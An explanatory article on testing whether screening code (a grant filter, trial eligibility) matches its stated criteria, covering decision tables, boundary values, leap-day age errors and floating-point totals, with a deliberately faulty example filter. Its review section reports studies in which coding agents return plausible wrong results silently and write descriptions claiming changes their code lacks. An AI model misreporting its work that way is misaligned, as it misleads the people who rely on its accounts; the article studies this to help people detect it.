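# Testing whether screening code follows its stated selection criteria

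## How a filter can differ from its description

Screening code reads a table of people or cases and selects which of them go forward. Employers use it to shorten lists of job applicants, hospitals to find patients who qualify for a trial, and funding bodies to sort grant applications. Someone first states in ordinary language who should get through, and then a person or, often now, an agent turns that statement into code. An agent is a system built around a large language model that takes a request in words, writes a program, runs it on the data and reports back. Its report usually describes the selection in sentences much like those of the request. Nothing guarantees that the description matches the program, but readers tend to take it as an account of what the program did.

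The *specification* is the plain-language statement of who should be admitted, rejected or referred. To *refer* a case is to send it to a person instead of deciding it by code. A *record* is one row of data about one person or case. The *executed filter* is the code that ran on the records, with its libraries and data types. The definition includes libraries and data types because they can change the result. For example, the same line of code computes a different age depending on whether the library reads 03/04/2008 as 4 March or 3 April.

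A *departure* is any difference between the specification and what the filter does when it runs. Some departures are coding mistakes. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis tasks, has an error category for cases where the agent understood the task but wrote incorrect code. One of its examples is a filter written with the right condition in mind but the wrong operator, boundary or combination of "and" and "or". Other departures are *unlisted criteria*, which are conditions that the filter applies but the specification does not mention. A tester can look for these by changing a single field at a time.

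### A grant filter in three lines

An imaginary grant programme has this specification:

> Admit an applicant who (a) is at least 18 on 1 September 2026, (b) lives in the district, (c) has at least 2 years of relevant experience, and (d) holds a bachelor's degree or higher or has at least 5 years of experience. Refer any application with a missing field in (a) to (d). Do not consider any other factors.

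An agent writes the filter in pandas, a widely used library for handling tables in the programming language Python:

```python
age = (closing - df.dob).dt.days // 365
ok = (age >= 18) & (df.district == "Yes") & (df.years > 2) & df.degree.isin(["Bachelor","Master","Doctorate"]) | (df.years >= 5)
ok &= ~(df.gap_months > 12)
```

`df` is the table, with one row per applicant, and `df.dob` is its column of birth dates. `closing` is the closing date, 1 September 2026. The first line counts the days from each birth date to the closing date, divides by 365 and drops the remainder. It stores each applicant's result in `age`.

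In the second line, pandas checks each row against five conditions: the age is 18 or more, the district column contains the text "Yes", the years of experience exceed 2, the degree is one of three listed words, and the years of experience are 5 or more. Each check gives True or False, and the operators between the conditions combine these results. According to Packt's *Boolean indexing*, a textbook chapter on selecting rows in pandas, `&` means "and", `|` means "or" and `~` means "not". pandas stores the combined result for each applicant in a new column, `ok`.

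The third line checks `gap_months`, the number of gap months in the applicant's work history. The condition in brackets is True where the gap exceeds 12 months, and `~` reverses that value. `&=` then combines the result with the existing `ok` column, so a row stays True only if it also passes this condition. Only applicants whose final value is True get in.

These three lines depart from the specification in six ways, labeled D1 to D6. Readers can look for the departures before the tests in later sections expose them one at a time. Reading the code is seldom enough by itself, because real screening code often runs to hundreds of lines and the person who relies on its output may not know Python.

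### Working out what should happen

A software test runs a program on an input and compares its output with the correct output. Each test case needs a set of expected results (Hoffman 1998, *A Taxonomy for Test Oracles*), and testers call the source of those results an oracle. For screening code, the input is an invented record, and the *expected outcome* is whether that record should be admitted, rejected or referred under the specification.

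The tester derives the expected outcome from the specification alone, before looking at what the filter does. An expected outcome taken from the code would match the filter's behaviour even where the filter departs from the specification. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input as a bottleneck in automated testing. The problem is fairly mild for screening, because a person with the four conditions of the grant specification on paper can settle most records in a few seconds, which is not true of a weather model's output.

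Here are three invented applicants, all born on 14 March 1990 and all without a gap in their work history.

| Record | Lives in district | Years of experience | Degree | Expected outcome | Executed filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 4 | Bachelor | admit | admit |
| 2 | No | 4 | Bachelor | reject | reject |
| 3 | Yes | 4 | Secondary school | reject | reject |

The first applicant has lived 13,320 days by the closing date. Dividing by 365 and dropping the remainder gives an `age` of 36, so every condition joined by `&` in the second line is True, and the third line changes nothing. The second applicant meets neither the district condition nor the alternative of 5 years' experience, and the third applicant has neither a listed degree nor 5 years' experience. All three outcomes match the description, so a tester who checked only these applicants would miss the six ways the filter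 departs from it.

Boundary cases are more likely than ordinary records to reveal a faulty filter. These are records at or next to the point where the specified outcome changes, or records with a missing or unusual value, such as an applicant whose eighteenth birthday falls on 1 September 2026 or one whose district field is blank. Similarly, a discount for people "over 60" and a discount for people "60 or over" differ only for people who are exactly 60, so a test without such a person cannot distinguish the two, however many other people it includes. Real data may contain nobody at that point, so testers build the records themselves. They can then measure how well a given set of records detects departures from the stated criteria.

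Working out outcomes by hand is slow beyond a few dozen records. *Differential testing* avoids most of that work by running two implementations of one specification on the same inputs and examining every disagreement. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, studies its use at Google, where engineers run two versions of the software on the same input. For a screening filter, the second version can be a *reference implementation*, a filter written from the specification alone by someone who has not seen the first. If the two filters disagree on 14 of 5,000 invented applicants, the tester has only those 14 records to settle by hand. The tester still has to work out which filter is wrong, and sometimes the fault lies in a specification that two careful people can read in two ways. Differential testing also misses any mistake that both filters share.

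### What a successful run leaves open

A filter with a wrong condition runs without an error message, so its fault is less visible than one that stops the program. Python can detect a missing column or a comparison that makes no sense for the column's data, but it doesn't check whether a condition matches what someone intended. All three lines of the grant filter are valid pandas, and they produce a column of True and False values of the right length.

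In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) use the term *silent errors* for plausible but incorrect outputs with no explicit sign of failure. They audited DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent that repeatedly checks its own work, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. DS-STAR scored zero on 580 tasks. In 405 of those (69.8%), or 38% of all tasks, it returned a normal-looking result without reporting a problem. In one of their examples, an agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side but merged them without a rule for pairing the rows. This matched every entry in one list with every entry in the other and produced a tidy table of 25 rows. In another, an agent lost a whole year of data when combining two tables, again without raising an error.

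Errors of scope or selection were the most common kind of silent error in DS-STAR's results, affecting 17.6% of the runs that delivered a substantive result. Yan and colleagues then built RADAR, which checks individual operations against what the agent has already observed in the data. With RADAR, silent errors in transforming data fell from 12.4% to 3.7% of delivered results, but silent errors of scope or selection fell only to 15.6%. This is probably because a missing pairing rule is visible in the operation itself, while checking who belongs in a selection requires interpreting the task specification, which RADAR leaves to the language model. The exact shares deserve some caution because Yan and colleagues conducted the audit themselves and used it to motivate their system.

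A natural response to code that fails is to try again until it runs. Necula (2026) measured how well this works in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs to answer 30 questions from Eurostat data, attempting each question three times in each of four conditions. An answer counted as exact only if the program ran and the dataset, filters, values, unit and form of the result were all correct.

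When the model was given the question, the dataset's name and the required output format, 71 of 90 programs ran, but 46 of those 71 gave a wrong answer without raising an error. The most common fault was a wrong filter, which occurred in 39 of the 90 runs. Adding a card that listed the dataset's codes and their meanings reduced that number to 4. When the model could also see error messages and make up to three attempts, all 90 programs ran, but 21 still gave a wrong answer. A comparison group with the same number of attempts but no error messages also produced 69 exact answers. The card alone had produced 46, so the extra attempts did help. These figures come from a second version of the experiment. In the first, an incomplete description of the output format had caused the scorer to mark correct answers as wrong.

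The closest published case to the grant filter is a selection by education described in *DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 210 data-engineering and data-analysis tasks. An agent had to filter the structured entries in the Education Requirement column and search the text in the Job Description column for further candidates. It filtered the first column correctly but never searched the second, so it analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838, a shortfall of 23%.

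A reader could not have spotted the mistake from the number 9,073, and the later calculations would have been wrong however carefully they were done. Lei and colleagues chose this case to illustrate a type of failure, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents make that particular mistake.

### What a plausible summary leaves open

A correct-looking result is more persuasive with a sensible explanation than alone. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which, according to the explanation, trial accounts were excluded, but the query that ran included them. The paper also reports an experiment on the underlying problem that a right answer can come from a wrong computation.

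Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, answered 100 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, a public collection of questions about databases, each with a reference query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data. It answered every question under three prompting conditions. In one, it wrote the query directly. In another, it first wrote a short plain-language summary of the intended operations. In the third, it first wrote an "execution contract", a structured list of the tables, filters and operations it was committing to use. A checking program compared each query's result with the reference result. Separately, it compared the query's operations, such as filters, joins and groupings, with those in the reference query. The quantity of interest is the share of correct answers that had an invalid computation.

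| Condition | Correct answers (of 100) | Computation invalid | Share of correct answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 20 | 11 | 55.0% | 31.5–76.9% |
| Summary, then query | 22 | 13 | 59.1% | 36.4–79.3% |
| Contract, then query | 24 | 11 | 45.8% | 25.6–67.2% |

Roughly half of the answers that an ordinary accuracy score would have counted as successes came from a computation that failed the check. The intervals are wide and overlap, so the data do not support a ranking of the three conditions. The checker can also flag a correct query that is phrased differently from the reference, which raises the shares of flagged answers by an unknown amount. Dutta and Moharir present the study as a proof of concept with one model and a deliberately simple set-up. It shows that the gap exists and can be measured, but does not indicate the rate in a stronger agent.

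A faulty filter can still select the right people if the data doesn't contain a case that would expose the error. For example, suppose applicants must live in the district, but the code never checks where they live. Its selections can be correct in a year when every applicant lives in the district, but will be wrong once someone from outside applies and meets the other criteria. Checking the filter's output on last year's applicants, even against a hand-compiled list, therefore tests only the conditions that affected that year's results.

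The experiment's checker also recorded whether the final answer followed from the query that ran and, where the model had written a summary or contract, from that as well. With neither, all 84 queries that ran passed. With a summary, only 67 of the 83 that ran passed. The difference suggests that the model sometimes described one set of operations in prose and then coded another, and Dutta and Moharir list summaries that diverge from the SQL among the failures they found. With a contract, all 82 that ran passed, so a structured commitment may keep the code closer to the stated plan than prose does, though 100 questions are limited evidence for that.

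Having the same agent write the filter again may not expose a mistake, because two versions can agree when both misread the criteria in the same way. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) examines cases where coding agents' software repairs were wrong but showed no outward sign of it. When a model failed a task on all five attempts, its repairs closely resembled one another because it had misread the task in the same way each time. Different models also tended to fail on the same tasks, although on 16 tasks only one model failed.

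In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) studied 23,247 pull requests (proposed changes to a program, with a written description for the reviewer) that five coding agents wrote during everyday software work. The researchers classed 1.7% of the pull requests as highly inconsistent with their descriptions. Of 432 descriptions that were partly or wholly inconsistent with the code, 45.4% claimed changes that the code did not contain, and 22.0% left out significant changes that it did.

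The 1.7% figure is less reassuring than it looks because it comes from a coarser test than the other figures. Gong and colleagues scored each description on whether its length suited the amount of changed code, whether the types of file it mentioned had really changed, and whether its wording fitted the kind of task. On a sample they had also judged by hand, the score identified 55% of the clearly misleading descriptions. A description of the grant filter that repeated the specification word for word could score well on all three criteria, because none of them compares a stated condition with the condition in the code.

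## Turning plain-language criteria into expected outcomes

The specification gives a clear expected outcome for most grant applicants, but not for a 17-year-old who left the degree field blank. This applicant should be rejected under the age condition but referred because of the missing field. Before running any tests, the tester therefore rewrites the specification as separate rules and decides what happens when they conflict.

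### From sentences to a decision table

Split into single statements, the specification becomes seven rules:

1. The applicant is 18 or older on 1 September 2026.
2. The applicant lives in the district.
3. The applicant has 2 or more years of relevant experience.
4. The applicant has a bachelor's degree or higher, or 5 or more years of experience.
5. If any field needed for rules 1 to 4 is missing, refer the application.
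6. If no such field is missing, admit the applicant when rules 1 to 4 all hold, and reject the applicant otherwise.
7. No other information changes the outcome.

The second half of rule 6 is an addition, because the specification covers whom to admit and whom to refer but not whom to reject. Most readers assume that an applicant who fails a condition is rejected, though a programme could also have a person review applicants who narrowly fail.

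A *decision table* lists the combinations of conditions and the outcome for each. A dash means the condition doesn't affect the outcome in that row.

| Row | Field missing | 18 or older | In district | Experience | Bachelor's or higher | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | – | – | – | – | refer |
| 2 | No | No | – | – | – | reject |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | – | – | reject |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | under 2 years | – | reject |
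| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | 2 to under 5 years | No | reject |
| 6 | No | Yes | Yes | 2 to under 5 years | Yes | admit |
| 7 | No | Yes | Yes | 5 years or more | – | admit |

Every possible applicant should fit exactly one row of the table. An applicant with no missing fields can be old enough or not, live in the district or not, fall into one of three bands of experience, and have a degree or not. That makes 24 combinations, 3 of which lead to admission. The table covers each combination once. A combination that fitted no row would mean the specification had a gap, and one that fitted two rows with different outcomes would mean it contradicted itself.

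The 17-year-old with the blank degree field belongs in row 1. Rule 5 covers any missing field, so the tester checks for blanks first.

### Questions that the wording leaves open

The table has a single column for experience, but condition (c) of the specification requires "relevant experience", while condition (d) requires only "experience". An applicant without a degree might have worked for 6 years, 3 of them in relevant jobs. The programme should admit this person if all work counts towards the 5 years in (d), but reject them if only relevant work counts.

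Many common phrases in selection criteria can be read in more than one way. For each one, a tester can look for a record whose outcome depends on which reading is used.

| Wording | Possible readings | Record that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| "over 2 years" | more than 2 years; 2 years or more | exactly 2 years |
| "between 18 and 25" | until the 25th birthday; until the 26th birthday | aged 25 and a half |
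| "aged 18 or older", with no date | on the day of applying; on the closing date | turns 18 between the two dates |
| "2 years of experience" | 2 full years; 2 years after rounding | 1 year and 9 months |
| "relevant experience" | paid work only; volunteering too | 3 years of volunteering in the field |
| a blank degree field | no degree; question not answered | blank degree field, 4 years of experience |

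The grant specification avoids some of these problems. It uses "at least", sets the date for calculating age and has a rule for missing fields. But it sets no date for calculating experience or residence, and it has no rule on rounding and no definition of "relevant". Code can apply a list of relevant occupations, or use a figure that staff have already checked, but it can't determine relevance from the word alone.

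Even rule 5, which covers missing fields, needs interpretation. Someone has to decide whether "n/a" counts as missing. Read literally, the rule also requires referring an applicant with 6 years' experience and a blank degree field to staff, who would then spend time on an application that qualifies with or without a degree.

Language models often write the code without raising such questions. For *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three necessary details from each of 419 programming problems and let models ask questions before writing the program. The problems needed 1.65 questions on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29 and GPT-5 asked 0.70. When two details were missing, the best model asked about both in only 8% of cases.

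Performance also depended on the kind of gap. Three of the five models compared by gap type always asked when numerical precision was unspecified, but none asked more than 12.5% of the time when a comparison rule, such as how to break a tie, was missing. Fang and colleagues tested models from 2025 without an agent's tools, so current agents may ask more often.

Developers surveyed for *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2026) said they seldom clarified ambiguous wording in their prompts, although they rated doing so as fairly useful.

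### Who settles the questions, and when

These are questions of policy, so whoever is responsible for the selection should answer them, such as the programme officer for a grant or the investigators for a clinical trial. A programmer or an agent can find the questions and describe what follows from each answer. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that only the user can ultimately confirm whether a specification is correct, because there is no other record of the user's intention to check it against.

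Suppose the officer in the grant example decides that only relevant experience counts in both (c) and (d), that staff count it up to the closing date without rounding, and that any blank leads to referral. The decision table then needs no changes, and the applicant with 3 relevant years out of 6 falls in row 5.

The officer should give these answers before anyone sees the filter's output. People who know that the filter rejected an applicant with 1 year and 9 months' experience may think "2 full years" is the obvious reading, when they might have found rounding just as natural if it had admitted the applicant. The officer may also know some of the applicants and which reading would favour them. If a new question comes up during testing, the tester can send the officer the record without the filter's decision and add the answer to the rules.

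### Why the tester should not start from the code

When the correct result is hard to know, a difficulty called the *oracle problem*, testers may take expected outcomes from the program itself. Some older test generators do this by design. According to *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), tools such as EvoSuite record a program's current behaviour and treat it as correct. The resulting tests help to detect later changes, but not existing faults.

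Suppose a trial is open to patients "up to and including 65", but the filter contains `age < 65`. A tester who reads the code first may write a test with rejection as the expected outcome for a 65-year-old. The filter will pass that test, and its mistake will look like correct behavior.

Language models sometimes make this error when they write tests for faulty code. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) studied 318 faulty pieces of Java code from real projects, along with their corrected versions. They asked 11 models to write tests and counted a test as misguided if it passed on the faulty version and failed on the corrected one. In one example, the code should have treated two pieces of text with the same characters as equal even though their data types differed. A model that saw the faulty code wrote a test requiring them to be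 unequal.

Models given the faulty code wrote more misguided tests and fewer tests that exposed the fault than models given the corrected code. Zhao and colleagues reduced this effect by replacing the code with a model-written description of what it was meant to do, but adding the description without removing the code was not enough.

The order of work also matters. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs written by five language models. Tests that the models wrote after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written independently. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the difference. Even the independent tests missed three-quarters of the faults, partly because the study excluded the faults that were easiest to detect.

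Despite this evidence, showing the model the code is common. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), a research roadmap, reviewed language-model methods for writing expected results and reports that 75% give the model the program, while 30% give it a specification.

### Tests written with and without the rules

A tester who doesn't see the code avoids one source of wrong expected outcomes, but still needs correct ones. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, measured how much a written specification helps. They prepared 26 small Python tasks, including 18 in which a short plain-language request left out edge cases that a fuller specification covered. For example, one task was to limit a number to a given range, and the specification required an error if the lower limit was above the upper one. The other 8 tasks were algorithmic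 problems, included as a comparison.

A model wrote each program from the request alone. Another model then wrote tests without seeing the program. In the baseline condition, this tester had the request and an instruction to cover invalid inputs and edge cases. In the specification condition, it also had a specification listing about five numbered rules, and it wrote one test for each rule. Both conditions used the same number of tests. When a program failed, a model tried to repair it. The final version counted as correct if it passed a hidden set of handwritten tests.

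On the eight main tasks, 62% of programs were correct after repair in the baseline condition and 100% in the specification condition. This 38-percentage-point gain was the same for programs by Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. On four tasks held back for a second check, the share of correct programs rose from 25% to 61%.

Haeri and Ghelichi also varied what the tester received, using 30 faulty programs by the two smaller models.

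| What the tester received | Faulty programs caught (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Request only | 0 |
| Request only, with twice as many tests | 3 |
| Request and an instruction to plan the cases first | 2 |
| Request and an instruction to test edge cases | 18 |
| Request and specification as a paragraph | 27 |
| Request and specification as numbered rules, one test each | 30 |

A plain paragraph worked almost as well as a list, so most of the benefit came from the content of the specification. With the paragraph, the tester missed 3 faulty programs, all from a task about splitting a sum of money. The tester knew the relevant rule but didn't write a test that triggered the fault. A numbered list makes such an omission easier to spot, which is a practical reason to split the grant specification into rules.

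The specification also reduced false alarms, where a test fails a correct program. On three tasks with less obvious rules, the false alarm rate was 33% at baseline and 0% with the specification. One of these tasks converted positive whole numbers into spreadsheet column names. All three sets of baseline tests required zero to cause an error, but the specification contained no such rule and the correct program returned empty text. In screening, the equivalent mistake would be reporting that a filter broke a criterion nobody had set.

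The quality of the tests depended on the rules behind them. When Haeri and Ghelichi deleted the rules about invalid inputs, the tests caught 6 of the 30 faulty programs instead of all 30. When they added a wrong rule, the tests still caught all 30, but 15 of 87 tests had a wrong expected result. Rules that a model derived from the request recovered only part of the benefit, because they mostly repeated the request.

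A tester with more information wrote better tests, as expected, so the experiment mainly shows how large the gain was and how poorly extra tests or general advice replaced the missing rules. The tasks were small, and Haeri and Ghelichi wrote them to contain unstated edge cases, so the gain could be smaller in ordinary work. However, they found the same pattern on six tasks with edge cases taken from published standards, where tests based on the specification caught every faulty program, compared with 32% for baseline tests. When models from other companies wrote both the programs and the tests, the share of correct programs rose by 28 points for GPT-5.3-codex and 19 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

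There was no gain on the algorithmic problems because the models solved them correctly in all 45 valid attempts. A screening filter is closer to the other 18 tasks, because the hard part is applying every stated condition at its boundaries. However, a filter also has to handle untidy tables, which these small functions did not.

### Settling a question with a concrete case

A programme officer may find it easier to say whether someone with exactly 2 years' experience should get in than to answer "Is the limit inclusive?" TiCoder, a system introduced in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), uses such cases to clarify requests for code. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests, each consisting of an input and a proposed result. TiCoder runs every test on every program and shows the user the test that divides the programs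 most evenly. The user accepts or rejects the proposed result, and TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with that answer.

The system uses a score to choose a test. If a test passes on *p* programs and fails on *f*, its score is the smaller number divided by the larger. A test that passes on 2 of 5 programs scores 2/3. One that passes on all 5 scores 0, because neither answer would help the system choose between the programs.

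Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried this with 15 programmers. Each completed three tasks that involved deciding which of several programs, if any, was correct. They were right 40% of the time with no tests to judge first, and 84% of the time when they first accepted or rejected two proposed results. When they had to supply the results themselves, they were right 64% of the time, but the improvement over having no tests was not statistically significant in so small a study.

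Some of the mistakes came from edge cases. One task was to find the smallest missing number in a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone shown that answer accepted it, but half of those who had to work it out answered 3. People may therefore be better at judging a proposed outcome than producing one, but they may also accept a wrong proposal that looks reasonable. In TiCoder, a wrong answer removes every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting users skip a question.

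TiCoder can only generate questions about points on which its candidate programs differ. If every program counts only relevant experience towards the 5 years in the grant specification, no test will reveal that another reading exists. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, starts by having a model list the open points in a request. For each point, the model writes two throwaway programs that resolve it differently and looks for an input on which their results differ. A person then chooses between the two results. The record of the point, the input and the chosen result, called a *decision pin*, exists before anyone writes the real program.

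For the grant, one pin would contain a question (whether all experience counts in (d)), an applicant (the one with no degree and 6 years of experience, 3 of them relevant), and an outcome ("reject"). The same record can guide the agent that writes the filter and later serve as a test of the filter.

Mitsui tried the method on 40 small programming tasks, each with one deliberate ambiguity. Two models produced a usable pin for the intended question in 85% and 90% of the tasks. When models wrote ordinary tests from the same requests, 42.7% of the 600 sets contained no test that could distinguish the two readings. The study did not measure how much work the decisions require from people. Real selection criteria also usually contain several open questions that can affect one another.

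### Letting a model draft the rules

A model can also write the rules themselves in a form a computer can check. *CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 15 models do this. Each model had to turn a prose description into code that checks which inputs are allowed and whether a program's result is right. This code, called a specification, passed only if it accepted every valid example and rejected every invalid one.

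GPT-5-mini had the best pass rate on 2,494 self-contained problems, at 47.0%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the best on 500 issues from real software projects, at 20.2%. The standard was strict, with more than 100 examples per task on average, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The kinds of error are more useful here than the pass rates. On the self-contained problems, GPT-5-mini's specifications accepted all the valid examples 82.0% of the time but rejected all the invalid ones only 59.7% of the time, so they were more often too loose than too strict. About half of the failures involved the wrong type or range of values. On the software projects, the models' specifications were more often too strict.

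It can be hard to notice that a rule is too loose. Lahiri describes a specification that expert reviewers had rated as strong, for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element in the result to appear in both lists but did not require the result to include the shared elements, so an empty result always satisfied it. Similarly, a filter that admits nobody satisfies "everyone admitted meets conditions (a) to (d)", even though that sounds like a fair summary of the grant specification.

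Lahiri describes a check that exposes this kind of looseness. The tester takes examples with known results, checks that the specification accepts them, then changes each result and checks that the specification rejects it. For the grant, the tester could take an adult in the district with a bachelor's degree and 4 years' relevant experience, whom the programme should admit, and change the outcome to "reject". The loose summary accepts the changed example, but rule 6 rejects it.

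## Choosing records at numeric and date thresholds

The decision table shows that an adult in the district with a bachelor's degree is admitted with 2 or more years of experience, but it doesn't show which numbers of years to test. In *equivalence partitioning*, the tester groups values that the program should treat the same way, then tries one or a few from each group. For this applicant, the groups are under 2 years (reject) and 2 years or more (admit). Kaner, in *Teaching Domain Testing*, compares this to stratified sampling, a way of choosing a few test cases from an almost infinite supply.

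If the tester picks applicants with 1 year and 4 years, the grant filter correctly rejects the first and admits the second. The tester therefore misses departure D2, where the code requires `years > 2` but the specification asks for at least 2. Zhao, Lyu and Min report in *A New Software Testing Approach Based on Domain Analysis* that partition testing, the method used here, is relatively ineffective against faults that move a threshold slightly.

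*Boundary-value analysis* tests the edges of the groups instead, because programmers make more mistakes there. It needs ordered values, such as years or dates, so it doesn't work for district names. If staff record experience to a tenth of a year, the edges are 1.9 and 2.0. Here are three adults in the district with a bachelor's degree and no gap in their work history.

| Years of experience | Expected outcome | Executed filter |
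|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | reject | reject |
| 2.0 | admit | reject |
| 2.1 | admit | admit |

Only the applicant with exactly 2.0 years exposes D2. A tester who drew values at random between 0.0 and 40.0 would have a 1 in 401 chance of drawing 2.0 for each record. Fifty records would miss it 88% of the time, and the tester would need about 1,200 for a 95% chance of drawing it at least once. The tools in a later section can generate random values closer to the thresholds.

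### Which values catch which mistakes

Hamburg and Roman (2025), in *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus*, explain two common versions of boundary-value analysis, using definitions from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which certifies testers. Two-value testing uses each edge and its nearest neighbour in the next group, here 1.9 and 2.0. Three-value testing also uses the neighbour on the other side of each edge, which adds 1.8 and 2.1.

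The correct condition is `years >= 2`. The table shows where some wrong conditions give a wrong outcome.

| Condition in the code | Wrong outcome at | Two-value testing | Three-value testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| `years > 2` (D2) | 2.0 | catches it | catches it |
| `years < 2` | all four values | catches it | catches it |
| `years <= 2` | 1.8, 1.9, 2.1 | catches it | catches it |
| `years != 2` | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0 | catches it | catches it |
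| `years == 2` | 2.1 | misses it | catches it |
| `years != 1.9` | 1.8 | misses it | catches it |
| `years >= 1.9` | 1.9 | catches it | catches it |
| `years >= 3` | 2.0, 2.1 | catches it | catches it |

Hamburg and Roman compare tests for a rule that a login name must have at least 6 characters. Testing lengths 5 and 6 catches 8 of 10 incorrect versions of the condition, and the other two need a length of 4 or 7. They suggest the extra tests may be worthwhile where the risk is high.

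Ordinary records also expose the two conditions that two-value testing misses. `years == 2` rejects an applicant with 4 years, and `years != 1.9` admits one with 1 year. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Advanced Level Syllabus* (2025) includes a standard based on this idea, reliable domain coverage. For a threshold like this one, it requires two values at the threshold and one further away on each side. The tester could therefore use 1.0, 1.9, 2.0 and 4.0 years and catch every mistake in the table.

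### On and off the border

Boundary-value analysis is closely related to an older theory, *domain testing*, which also explains what a pair of values can miss. *A Domain Strategy for Computer Program Testing* (White and Cohen, 1980) treats the conditions in a program as borders that divide all possible inputs into domains. Inputs in the same domain follow the same path through the program. If a condition is wrong, its border is misplaced and some inputs follow the wrong path.

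The tester picks an *on point*, which lies on the border, and an *off point*, which lies just beside it in the neighbouring domain. For "at least 2 years", these are 2.0 and 1.9. For "more than 2 years", the tester uses 2.1 and 2.0 under either of two definitions. ISTQB calls 2.1 the on point and 2.0 the off point, while the university course notes in SWEN90006's *Boundary-Value Analysis* reverse the labels.

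Tian (2007), in *Software Quality Engineering*, lists five ways a border can be wrong. Each needs a different kind of record.

| Error | Example | Record that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The border value is on the wrong side | `years > 2` | on point |
| The border has shifted | `years >= 3` or `years >= 1.5` | on point if too few get in, off point if too many do |
| The border has tilted | an income limit rises too slowly with household size | on points at small and large households |
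| A border is missing | the code never checks age | off point |
| There is an extra border | the code rejects gaps of more than 12 months | none chosen from the specification, except by luck |

The last error needs a separate search, because the specification gives the tester no border to start from.

An off point also reveals only shifts at least as large as its distance from the border (SWEN90006). For example, an applicant with 1.9 years cannot reveal `years >= 1.95`. *A Close Look at Domain Testing* (Clarke, Hassell and Richardson, 1982) describes the goal as showing that the border is correct within an acceptable error bound. The tester sets that bound by choosing how close to the border to put the off point.

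### A birthday that comes four days early

The choice of test records determines whether the tester finds D1, the fault in the filter's age calculation. The filter divides the days since birth by 365, so it treats applicants as 18 after 6,570 days. Someone who turns 18 on the closing date has lived 6,574 days, because 2012, 2016, 2020 and 2024 were leap years. The filter's result is therefore four days too early.

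All the applicants below live in the district and have a bachelor's degree, 4 years of experience and no gap.

| Date of birth | Days to closing date | Age in the filter | True age | Expected outcome | Executed filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2008 | 6,574 | 18 | 18 | admit | admit |
| 2 September 2008 | 6,573 | 18 | 17 | reject | admit |
| 3 September 2008 | 6,572 | 18 | 17 | reject | admit |
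| 4 September 2008 | 6,571 | 18 | 17 | reject | admit |
| 5 September 2008 | 6,570 | 18 | 17 | reject | admit |
| 6 September 2008 | 6,569 | 17 | 17 | reject | reject |

Two-value testing with a step of one day uses the first two records, and the second exposes the fault. A tester who used a step of one month would compare 1 September with 1 October and miss the fault, because the October applicant has lived 6,544 days and the filter correctly rejects them. The records after 2 September show the size of the error. The filter is wrong for four days in a row, which matches the four leap days and suggests that leap days are the cause.

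A common fix is to divide by 365.25, the average length of a year with leap days. Eighteen such years make 6,574.5 days, so the filter would reject everyone in the table, including the applicant who turns 18 on the closing date. This time the test at the off point would pass and the test at the on point would fail, so the tester needs both. Comparing dates directly avoids the problem, since an applicant is old enough if they were born on or before 1 September 2008.

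The error from dividing age in days by 365 grows with age. In a trial open to patients aged 65 or under, it would wrongly exclude people for the last 16 days before their 66th birthday. If the closing date were 28 February in an ordinary year, the specification would also have to state whether people born on 29 February turn 18 that day or on 1 March.

### Choosing the step size

The right step between test values is the smallest difference the data can record. For a date of birth, that is one day. For experience, it depends on how the programme stores the figure. The step is one month if staff enter whole months, or a tenth of a year if they enter years to one decimal place. Hamburg and Roman recommend first deciding which values are possible and, for continuous quantities such as speed or weight, choosing a level of precision.

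Rounding can change a value before the filter reads it. An applicant who has worked for 1 year, 11 months and 2 weeks has about 1.96 years of experience. The programme officer decided that staff should not round, so this applicant should be rejected. But if the database rounds to one decimal place, it stores 2.0, and even a correct filter admits the applicant. A tester who enters 1.9 and 2.0 directly into the filter's table will miss this error. If the system calculates experience from employment dates, the tester should enter dates that fall one day short of two years and run the whole process.

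Computers also store most decimal fractions as approximations, known as floating-point numbers. Suppose an applicant's three relevant jobs lasted 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7 years. Adding them in that order with Python's `+` gives 1.9999999999999998, so `years >= 2` rejects the applicant. Adding 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 gives exactly 2.0, so an applicant with the same jobs in a different order passes. To expose this, the tester needs a record whose total reaches the threshold through addition, not one with 2.0 already in the experience column. Counting whole days or months avoids the problem.

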